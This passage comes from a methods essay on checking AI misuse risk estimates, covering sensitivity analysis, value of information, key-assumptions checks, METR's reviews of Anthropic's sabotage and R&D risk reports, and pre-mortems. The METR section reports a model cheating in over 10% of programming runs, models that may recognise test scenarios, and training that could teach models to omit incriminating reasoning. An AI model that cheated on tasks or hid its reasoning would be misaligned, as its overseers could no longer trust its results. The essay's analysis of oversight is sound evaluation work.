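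Phillippo and colleagues draw a similar boundary around an "invariant region", inside which the recommendation stays the same. One of the clot-dissolving trials supplied two estimates that could share a bias. Shifting the first by 0.12 made treatment 4 the best choice. Shifting the first by 0.14 and the second by 0.02 made treatment 5 best, whereas shifting only the second would have required an implausible change of 5.28 to make treatment 5 best. In this example, analyzing the two estimates jointly mainly changed which treatment became the best choice.

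An analyst can't draw a boundary in four dimensions but can report points on it. The simplest is the equal-ratio point from earlier, where every factor in the worked example is 1.88 times its base-case value (the fourth root of 12.5). Phillippo and colleagues suggest reporting the boundary point closest to the starting estimate. If distance is measured in standard deviations on the log scale, that point is 2.6 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.0018, an uplift of 4.1 and an efficacy of 93.3%. It allows larger errors in less certain inputs, so it describes the most plausible way for the estimate to be wrong. Unlike the equal-ratio point, it depends on the input ranges.

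### Whether learning an input would change the decision

An analyst who is willing to use distributions can add two other measures. The probability of exceeding the line, 10.5% in the worked example, counts how often the release decision would be wrong but not how badly. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticise the usual sensitivity measures for this reason, and propose one that also counts the cost of a wrong decision. The expected value of perfect information about an input X is

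EVPI(X) = E[max over a of E(V_a | X)] − max over a of E(V_a)

Here a is an option, such as releasing or withholding a model, and V_a is its payoff. The first term is the average payoff if the decision-maker learns X before choosing, and the second is the payoff from choosing now. Their difference, the EVPI, equals the probability that learning X changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does. If no possible value of X would change the choice, the EVPI is zero, however uncertain X is.

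For example, suppose another model faces either 0.2 or 20 attempts a year, with equal probability. Its leakage has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 6%, while p and U keep their base-case values. The developer releases a model if the expected frequency of added attacks is below 0.001 a year. For this model, the expected frequency is 10.1 × 0.001 × 2 × 0.024 = 0.00048, so the developer would release it.

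- Learning the number of attempts changes the expected frequency to either 0.00001 or 0.00096. Both are below the line, so the EVPI is zero.
- Learning the leakage changes it to either 0.0004 or 0.0012. The higher figure would stop the release.

The number of attempts accounts for 98% of the variance on the log scale, yet learning it alone would not change the decision. Suppose the benefits of release are worth exactly 0.001 attacks a year, as the tolerance line implies. The EVPI for leakage is then 10% × (0.0012 − 0.001), or 0.00002 attacks a year. Learning both inputs would be worth 0.00007, because the developer could then withhold the model only when both were high. An input with an EVPI of zero can therefore still be worth studying if research on other inputs is also planned.

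Applied to the original worked example, the method gives these results:

| Input learned | Chance that it stops the release | EVPI, attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 14.7% | 0.00024 |
| p | 16.1% | 0.00014 |
| U − 1 | 15.8% | 0.00011 |
| N | 14.3% | 0.00007 |

Leakage and N are almost equally likely to cross their switching values, but learning the leakage is worth more than three times as much as learning N, because leakage can exceed its switching value by a much larger factor.

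Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, applied the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, gave 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs. Perfect information about any one of those five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, and the single input most worth learning was one they had not flagged. Learning all the inputs at once would have been worth about six weeks. These figures depend on distributions that Felli and Hazen constructed from the original ranges, so EVPI cannot replace a switching value where nobody trusts the distributions.

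### Numeric tolerance lines for AI

All these measures need a tolerance line, and most AI developers have not set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies' safety frameworks and found none that expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. (Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the review.) Some frameworks do contain numbers, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes several of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a form of threshold that includes probability but did not specify the values.

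| Who | What the number describes | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| Magic, 2024 | A tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure | None |
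| Meta, 2025 | Automated discovery and use of software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | None |
| OpenAI, 2023, later dropped | More than twofold time savings on key cyber tasks | None |
| Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | A rise of Y percentage points in the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage | Yes, but X and Y have no values |

The Magic and 2023 OpenAI figures resemble limits on uplift, so Murray and colleagues' objection to capability lines applies to them. In the worked example, an uplift of 10 crosses the tolerance line unless safeguard efficacy is above 94.4%.

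Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds, and criticise existing ones for vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift. They propose using Bayesian networks, the type of model SaferAI uses, to combine test results, incident data and expert opinion. Their phishing example includes variables for how convincing a message is and how often defences detect it. The network would calculate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and analysts could vary its inputs to find a tolerable limit for each. But their sample threshold is still written in words, describing AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope or rapidly shifts the threat landscape. They acknowledge that this keeps some of the faults they criticise, and they do not propose a numerical line for society to adopt.

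According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The developer's line in the worked example, one mass-casualty event in 1,000 years, allows an event ten times as often as the upper nuclear limit, and the event is far worse than a single death. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear limits apply to each plant and the developer's line applies to an AI model used all over the world, but it suggests that the invented line is lenient.

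### Objections to a sharp line

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes both the right thresholds and the way to set them as unclear. Jackson and colleagues regard the definition of intolerable risk as a question for society that cannot be settled by statistics. A reviewer can therefore treat the tolerance line as another uncertain input. If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the worked example's switching values would be 2.5 attempts, a success rate of 0.00125, an uplift of 3.5 and an efficacy of 97.5%, all well inside the ranges. The line also has a switching value. Someone who compares the line with the expected frequency would approve the release only if they could tolerate an added attack every 1,630 years. People who disagree about the line can use this value to check whether their disagreement affects the decision.

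An expected value can also hide a small chance of a much higher frequency. A model that is certain to add 0.0006 attacks a year has the same expected frequency as one with a 6% chance of adding 0.01 and a 94% chance of adding nothing, but the second could reach ten times the tolerance line. A percentile does not solve the problem. HM Treasury cautions that the 90th percentile often misses rare, extreme outcomes, and in the worked example the worst tenth of draws accounts for 77% of the expected attacks. A regulator could set two tests, one for the expected frequency and one for the probability of exceeding the line. If that probability were limited to 5%, the worked example would pass the first test, at 0.00061 attacks a year, but fail the second. Neither test distinguishes an attack that kills a thousand people from one that kills a million, so those need separate lines.

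The most practical objection is that a sharp line gives developers a reason to adjust their inputs until the result falls below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports the same concern about regulatory categories, which companies may try to game to reduce their obligations. HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a project merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a cut-off, but for a different reason, which is that the ratio leaves out benefits nobody can price. Developers gain less from landing just below a line if there are two lines, as in the nuclear industry, and those who fall between them must still reduce the risk as far as practicable.

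Reviewers can also use published switching values to detect small adjustments to the inputs. A developer whose honest estimate is 0.0012 could bring it down to 0.00095 by lowering each of the four factors by 6%, but the switching values would then show that raising any one of them by about 5% crosses the line. Larger adjustments are harder to catch. Halving all four factors turns 0.00128 into 0.00008, the worked example's base case, and the switching values show the same wide margin. A reviewer can detect that only by checking the evidence and assumptions behind each input.

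## Key-assumptions checks

Intelligence analysts have a standard procedure for examining the assumptions behind a judgement, the key-assumptions check. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of analytic techniques, sets it out in four steps:

1. Write down the current judgement.
2. List every premise that has to be true for the judgement to hold, including those that nobody has stated.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and in what circumstances it would not be.
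4. Keep only the premises that the judgement cannot do without.

The check grew out of "linchpin analysis", which Douglas MacEachin promoted as head of the CIA's analysts in the early 1990s. He had worked on arms control with policy officials who told him bluntly which intelligence they found useful. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he replaced academic terms that CIA staff disliked, calling key variables "drivers" and hypotheses about them "linchpins". Linchpins are the assumptions that hold an argument together, and analysts had to spell them out. He also made managers attend workshops on the method.

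The best-known example of the failure this check is meant to prevent came about a decade later. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. Analysts had assumed that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections because he had weapons to hide, so they interpreted a lack of evidence as successful concealment. A check would have prompted them to consider other explanations for the obstruction, such as a wish to keep Iran guessing. But the CIA already had linchpin analysis, so having a method available was not enough to prevent the failure.

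The RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper in which analysts did a thorough key-assumptions check. They identified four assumptions underlying a widely shared judgement. For each one, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in that evidence and what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

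### The nuclear version

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance NUREG-1855 (2009, revised in 2017) treats an assumption as key if a reasonable alternative could change a decision that a plant's risk model supports, such as whether to allow a change to the plant's equipment. Analysts first list the points on which experts have no agreed model and they had to assume something, for example how a coolant pump's seals behave once cooling fails. They drop the points that cannot affect the decision, then rerun the model with other assumptions for the rest. An alternative assumption typically changes the decision by pushing the result past an acceptance guideline. One such guideline treats an increase in the frequency of core damage of less than one in a million a year as very small.

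An alternative assumption counts as reasonable only if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original's. That rule keeps out far-fetched objections in a field with decades of experiments and operating records. It would work badly for AI misuse, where most assumptions, including the developer's own, lack broad acceptance. Reviewers of AI misuse estimates need a less strict rule, such as accepting any alternative that an informed person has defended in writing.

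### Grading where a number came from

Some assumptions concern the quality of an input's source. Pedigree scoring grades how a number was produced, separately from the width of its range. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed it in 1990 as part of a notation for reporting uncertain figures. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later applied it to environmental models on a 0-to-4 scale. The last column below shows scores for the worked example's 98% safeguard efficacy, assuming that figure came from thousands of requests in an in-house test.

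| Criterion | Score of 4 | Score of 0 | Safeguard efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how closely the thing measured matches the thing wanted | An exact measure | No clear relation | 2 |
| Empirical basis | A large sample of direct measurements | Crude speculation | 4 |
| Method | The best available practice | No visible rigour | 2 |
| Validation | Agreement with independent measurements | None | 0 |

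The total is 8 out of 16, but the zero is more informative to a reviewer. The developer has measured something precisely, but nobody has compared it with what happens to real attackers. Adding the scores also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and there is no good argument for doing so.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues plot each input's pedigree against its contribution to the spread of results, and first examine those with a weak pedigree and a large contribution. Leakage, which accounts for 48% of the variance on the log scale in the worked example, would be one of these. The number of attempts accounts for only 11%, but that share depends on the range chosen for the input, so it is also a guess if someone guessed the range.

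### The check applied to the worked example

The developer judges that its model adds less than 0.001 mass-casualty attacks a year. The table lists six assumptions behind this judgement, with invented evidence. The third column gives observable signs that an assumption is failing, which planners call signposts. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

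| Assumption | Evidence for it | Sign that it has failed | Added attacks a year if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attracts no new attackers | None, because the formula leaves them out | Court cases in which a chatbot prompted the first attempt | 0.0002 to 0.0022 |
| All requests pass through the safeguards | A yearly check of the product list | Filter logs show less traffic than billing records | 0.00028, if 5% of attempts bypass them |
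| The uplift study drew out the model's full ability | One study with a short time limit | Testers with more time or computing power get better results | 0.00032, if uplift is 9 |
| Safeguards stop persistent attackers as well as they stop test requests | In-house tests | A working bypass circulates online | 0.0008, if efficacy is 80% |
| Nobody steals the weights | No known theft | A copy appears outside the company | 0.004, if every attacker uses it |
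| Attackers have no equally useful AI model elsewhere | A comparison with rivals at release | A freely downloadable model gives the same uplift | Close to 0 |

Only the first and fifth assumptions can push the result above the threshold by failing alone. The fifth need only fail partly, since the result exceeds the threshold once about 23% of attempts use the stolen copy. The second, third and fourth assumptions also belong on the list, because keeping only the other two would repeat the tornado diagram's mistake of ignoring combinations. If 5% of attempts bypass the safeguards and uplift is also 9, the result is 0.0011, which is above the threshold. The earlier test of pairs found that high uplift combined with weak safeguards exceeds it too.

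If the sixth assumption is false, the estimate is too high. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from this model, so the model adds almost no risk. But the total risk of an attack would be no lower, and a regulator might care more about the total.

Outside reviewers have questioned the third assumption for a real model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which examines Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk, looks at a test in which people and the model worked on RNA sequences. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and up to two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may have understated what the model can do.

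### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest use of such checks on AI risk is in METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting harmfully on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

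Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records an earlier use of such a checklist with OpenAI, for GPT-5. Among the assumptions put to Anthropic were these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower the abilities under test.
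- Training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests at any point in training.
- METR knew everything that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities.

METR cannot publish the answers, but it has described how one of them changed. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The answer mattered because a model that loses reward for writing incriminating thoughts may learn to leave them out, which would make their absence weaker evidence of good intentions.

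METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed. By publication it had interviewed only one employee, a volunteer who had not seen the answers. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is a weak test.

METR grades each disagreement by its effect on the conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects the conclusion. An earlier version of the October review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version had 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had settled some of the old ones in conversation, so the drop does not equal the number of repairs. One remaining complaint was that the report should state which evidence, if wrong, would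 change its conclusion, as the CIA's fourth step requires.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was over whether Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for dangerous goals, was sensitive enough to find them. METR expected the model to be able to recognise artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them might reveal little. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In METR's own testing, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. None of this behaviour was severe, but it suggested that the assessment could have missed something worse.

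The weakness affected several arguments because they depended on the same assessment. Anthropic's report considered eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and METR judged the arguments about three of them weaker for this reason. Anthropic had also listed the claims that must hold for its assessment to extend to later models. METR wanted the list to include a claim from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because a model could have more chances for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. After Anthropic revised its text, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues.

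METR agreed partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and it would have been less confident without that evidence. Evidence from after a release cannot support the initial decision to release a model.

In May 2026 METR turned to Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR had several objections:

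- The lowest answer available was "<50%". Sixteen people could all choose it while each believed that the chance was 40%.
- Five people first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, and four of them ended up under 50%.
- The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
- The survey's title and wording made clear that the company was trying to rule the ability out.

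METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even gentle follow-up biases the results if only people with worrying answers receive it, because their answers can only move down. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The review also found two premises that Anthropic had not argued for. One was that only full automation of research would be dangerous. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress by doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. The other was that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted evidence for it. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but again relied on outside evidence.

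In the autumn, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal report. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help competitors build AI faster. Readers therefore cannot repeat the check and have to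 trust METR's judgement.

Like Anthropic's reports, METR's reviews are mainly qualitative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) numbers its premises so that they are easy to find, and includes the completeness of its threat model among the claims to be defended. But readers cannot calculate how much each premise matters. For example, the report calls it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe, hidden tendency to misbehave in all settings. It supports this with four weaker claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Four pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but without numbers readers cannot tell how much independence Anthropic assumed.

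### Evidence that the checks work

The revised answer about training pressure shows that a checklist can expose a false premise. Whether checks usually improve judgements is harder to establish. Artner and colleagues found that US intelligence agencies had made little effort to evaluate structured analytic techniques, the family that includes the key-assumptions check. They ran a small pilot study of their own:

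| Documents | Number | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which mostly predicted that current trends would continue. However, analysts chose whether to use a technique, so the difference could exist because more careful analysts used them or because they were used on more open questions. The RAND team judged quality by reading the papers and did not measure whether the predictions came true. Only one of the CIA assessments was built around an assumptions check. One of the council's papers rested on a crucial assumption that the team thought was open to challenge, and many others listed their assumptions without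 considering alternatives.

Earlier experiments, which Artner and colleagues summarise, gave mixed results. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. The method reduced people's tendency to favour their existing view, but only among those without a professional background in intelligence.

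Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, combined a survey, a literature review and an experiment. Of 80 analysts surveyed at one US agency, a third said they never used the techniques, and those with training used them more. Time pressure had no statistically significant link with use, although analysts told the RAND team that the techniques took too long. The literature review, based on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for three techniques: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The key-assumptions check was not among them. Support for devil's advocacy is disputed, since Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it made people more confident in the view they already held.

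Coulthart also found that working face to face reduces creativity, and the result of an experiment with 21 graduate students was consistent with this. The sample is tiny, but having each reviewer write a list of assumptions before the group meets is an easy precaution.

*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) raises a more basic objection, based on existing research on judgement rather than a new experiment. Many biases have an opposite, so a technique that corrects overconfidence can push an analyst into underconfidence. Chang and colleagues also argue that designers of these techniques neglect noise, the inconsistency between judgements of the same case. Splitting one judgement into many smaller ones can add noise, because each has its own error.

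A later controlled test supports their doubts about one technique, analysis of competing hypotheses. Christopher Karvetski and David Mandel (2020) asked 227 people to assign probabilities to two hypotheses in six cases with evidence of varying reliability. Those who used the technique were no more coherent in their judgments than those who used no technique. The result does not apply directly to key-assumptions checks, in which people look for premises rather than assign probabilities.

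A fairer test would measure whether reviewers find planted flaws. Researchers could write a risk report that rests on a premise they know is false, such as the claim that all traffic passes through the filters, and randomly assign reviewers to two groups. One group would use the four steps, and the other would review the report in its usual way. The researchers could then count how many people in each group found the flaw and how many sound assumptions each group wrongly rejected.

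## Assumption-based planning and pre-mortems

When a developer releases a model, a key-assumptions check identifies the beliefs that the risk estimate depends on. Some of those beliefs may later become false, for example because attackers learn how to get past the filters. Assumption-based planning adds a way to notice when this happens and a response decided in advance. A pre-mortem is a shorter exercise in which team members imagine that their plan has failed and explain why.

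### The five steps

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, an approach that breaks down when the future is very uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from an existing plan and take five steps:

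1. List the important assumptions behind the plan, much as in a key-assumptions check.
2. Find the ones that a plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, the events or thresholds that clearly warn of an assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

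Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes the assumptions that matter most as both load-bearing and vulnerable. It illustrates the last two steps with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour to lend you their car if yours breaks down is a hedging action.

The Army case began with a draft doctrine from September 1990. Dewar and his team read the documents, interviewed their writers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Eight were unstated, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective.

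The team ran a Delphi study with 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to find out what might make these assumptions fail. Participants imagined waking up after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they considered both possible and important. The team then took four of the assumptions to a three-day workshop.

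For the long-range weapons, the workshop's signposts included another country demonstrating technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. The main shaping action was to fund research on countermeasures. But the first sign of trouble might also be a war in which the weapons failed, so Dewar and colleagues wanted some hedging to start immediately. According to Dewar, finding an assumption of this kind led the Army to address the need to keep its lead in long-range weapons explicitly in its doctrine. (He dates the episode to 1987, which doesn't match the 1990 draft.)

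Another assumption, that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, was much harder to monitor. The workshop could not find any single event that would show whether it still held. For example, United Nations troops might take over one peacekeeping mission without replacing the Army in its broader role.

An organisation rarely has the resources to take every shaping and hedging action at once, so Dewar and colleagues ask which ones can wait. An action can wait only if a signpost will give enough warning to complete it in time or, where no warning is likely, if the organisation could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed.

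### Conditions for withdrawal

In the worked example, the developer assumes that safeguard efficacy stays at 98% after release. This assumption is load-bearing, because efficacy has a switching value of 91.3% when the other inputs are uncertain. It is also vulnerable, since a single bypass posted online could cause a fall of that size within a day. A plan for it might look like this:

| Element | Plan |
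|---|---|
| Signpost | Each week, automated testers run 200 complete simulated attacks on the live product, rephrasing and retrying as real attackers would. The alarm goes off if ten or more succeed. |
| Shaping action | The developer pays outsiders who report bypasses and retrains its filters on what they find. |
| Hedging action | Before release, the developer builds and rehearses a way to cut off everyone except vetted customers, and names staff who can do so without asking permission. |

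If the simulated attacks represent real ones, about four should succeed each week at 98% efficacy, and about 17 at 91.3%. Chance alone would set off the alarm roughly once every two and a half years, and the test would miss a fall to 91.3% in fewer than 2% of weeks.

The model also gives a time limit for responding to a safeguard failure. With efficacy at 98% and the other inputs uncertain, the expected frequency is 0.00023 attacks a year. If the safeguards failed completely, it would rise to 0.0115, and the expected total for the year would reach the tolerance line after about 25 days. Quarterly tests would be too slow, but weekly tests would usually leave two weeks or more to confirm the result and act.

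The 25-day estimate is generous because it assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year. Attackers who heard about a bypass could all use it on the first day, and withdrawing the model would not take back what they had learned. Only about 7% of a year's attempts can get the model's full help without crossing the tolerance line. Under the rule about warning time, the developer therefore needs to have the cut-off ready before release.

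The developer can now attach conditions to its estimate that the model adds 0.00008 attacks a year. It might write: "We will keep the model on sale while fewer than ten of the 200 weekly attacks succeed. If ten or more succeed, we will restrict access within 48 hours and restore it only after three weeks of normal results." An auditor can check whether the developer has kept that promise.

Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, and note that the planners may not be the best people to monitor them. An AI developer loses revenue when a signpost is triggered, so an outside body should run the tests. That body could also compare filter logs with billing records, which might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters much sooner.

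Anthropic has listed the claims that its sabotage assessment relies on for later models, which is a step toward assumption-based planning. It could add signposts to show when one of those claims is failing, and hedging actions to commit itself to a response. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot withdraw the copies, so it cannot make the same commitment, and its estimate has to hold for as long as people use them.

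### Running a pre-mortem on a risk estimate

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise for people who have doubts about a plan but are reluctant to voice them. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have covered them all.

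In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kick-off meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in use. The algorithm's developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

A very low risk estimate also gives a statistical reason to start by assuming failure. Suppose a team is 90% confident that its model adds one attack in 12,500 years, and gives a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100 years. If an attack happened in the first year, the chance that the lower estimate was wrong would rise to 93%. The team should then look for the error rather than attribute the attack to bad luck.

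The following script adapts Klein's procedure, with details from EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide by contractors who run US Department of Energy sites:

1. Invite the people who built the estimate and several who have no stake in it. Explain the risk chain and its base case.
2. Read this aloud: "It is a year after release. An attacker has killed thousands of people, and investigators have established that the attack would have failed without our model. We estimated that this would happen once in 12,500 years. Assume that we were wrong, not unlucky. Write down what we got wrong."
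3. Let everyone write in silence for up to 20 minutes.
4. Go round the table, taking one answer from each person until nobody has any left. Klein starts with the project manager, but for a risk estimate it may be better to start with an outsider, so that the developer's view does not set the tone.
5. For each answer, decide whether to change an input, add a pathway or run a new test, and give someone the job.

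The answers below are invented. Each figure changes only the part of the worked example that the answer concerns.

| Answer | What the reviewer does | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| "A bypass gave everyone full help for two months before we closed it." | Changes an input: average leakage over the year becomes 18.3% | 0.00073 |
| "The help came through our coding product, which has weaker filters." | Adds a pathway: 10% of attempts use it, and its filters remove half the added risk | 0.00027 |
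| "The attacker was a trained chemist, but our uplift study used beginners." | Runs a new test: repeats the study with trained people | 0.00016, if uplift proves to be 5 |
| "The attacker split the work between twenty accounts." | Runs a new test: has testers do the same | 0.0004, if efficacy proves to be 90% |

None of these answers crosses the tolerance line on its own, but the first three together give 0.0018.

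### What the experiments measured

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which compared imagining that an event had certainly happened with considering that it might happen. He writes that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 30% was an increase in the number of reasons people gave. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not show that people identified reasons more correctly. EFCOG makes a claim similar to Klein's and cites his article.

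Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Each student worked under one of five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. A developer's team might likewise lose much of the caution it gained from a pre-mortem once it had written down some fixes.

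Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual pre-mortems did not differ significantly in their effects on confidence, but the sample is too small to show that the two work equally well.

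The best evidence about the quality of the answers comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also summarises. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Judges who did not know which method a team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and more of the problems from the real project. This is evidence that the method can find real risks, but it comes from a single engineering case.

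A team may identify a problem in a pre-mortem and still not act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams on year-long projects. The teams produced an average of 17.8 possible reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. Excessive complexity was one of their main worries, but few teams simplified their games.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, but it also made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on factors outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. The participants were assessing their own predictions and goals, much as a developer assesses its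 own estimate. A developer's team may therefore blame a brilliant attacker instead of questioning its filters, which is why the script rules out bad luck as an explanation.

None of these findings shows that a pre-mortem makes a probability more accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Spending an hour imagining a massacre might also make it seem more likely than it is, since people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. So a reviewer should not ask participants for a new overall probability at the end of the session. The reviewer should instead use their answers to decide what to investigate, and change the inputs based on the evidence found.

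### Choosing between the methods

| | Assumption-based planning | Pre-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The plan and the documents behind it | An imagined failure |
| What it tends to find | Unstated premises that could fail later | Specific ways to fail, including worries that people had kept to themselves |
| Cost | For the Army: document analysis, interviews, a three-round Delphi study and a three-day workshop | About three hours of a team's time |
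| Output | Signposts and agreed actions | A list of possible causes |

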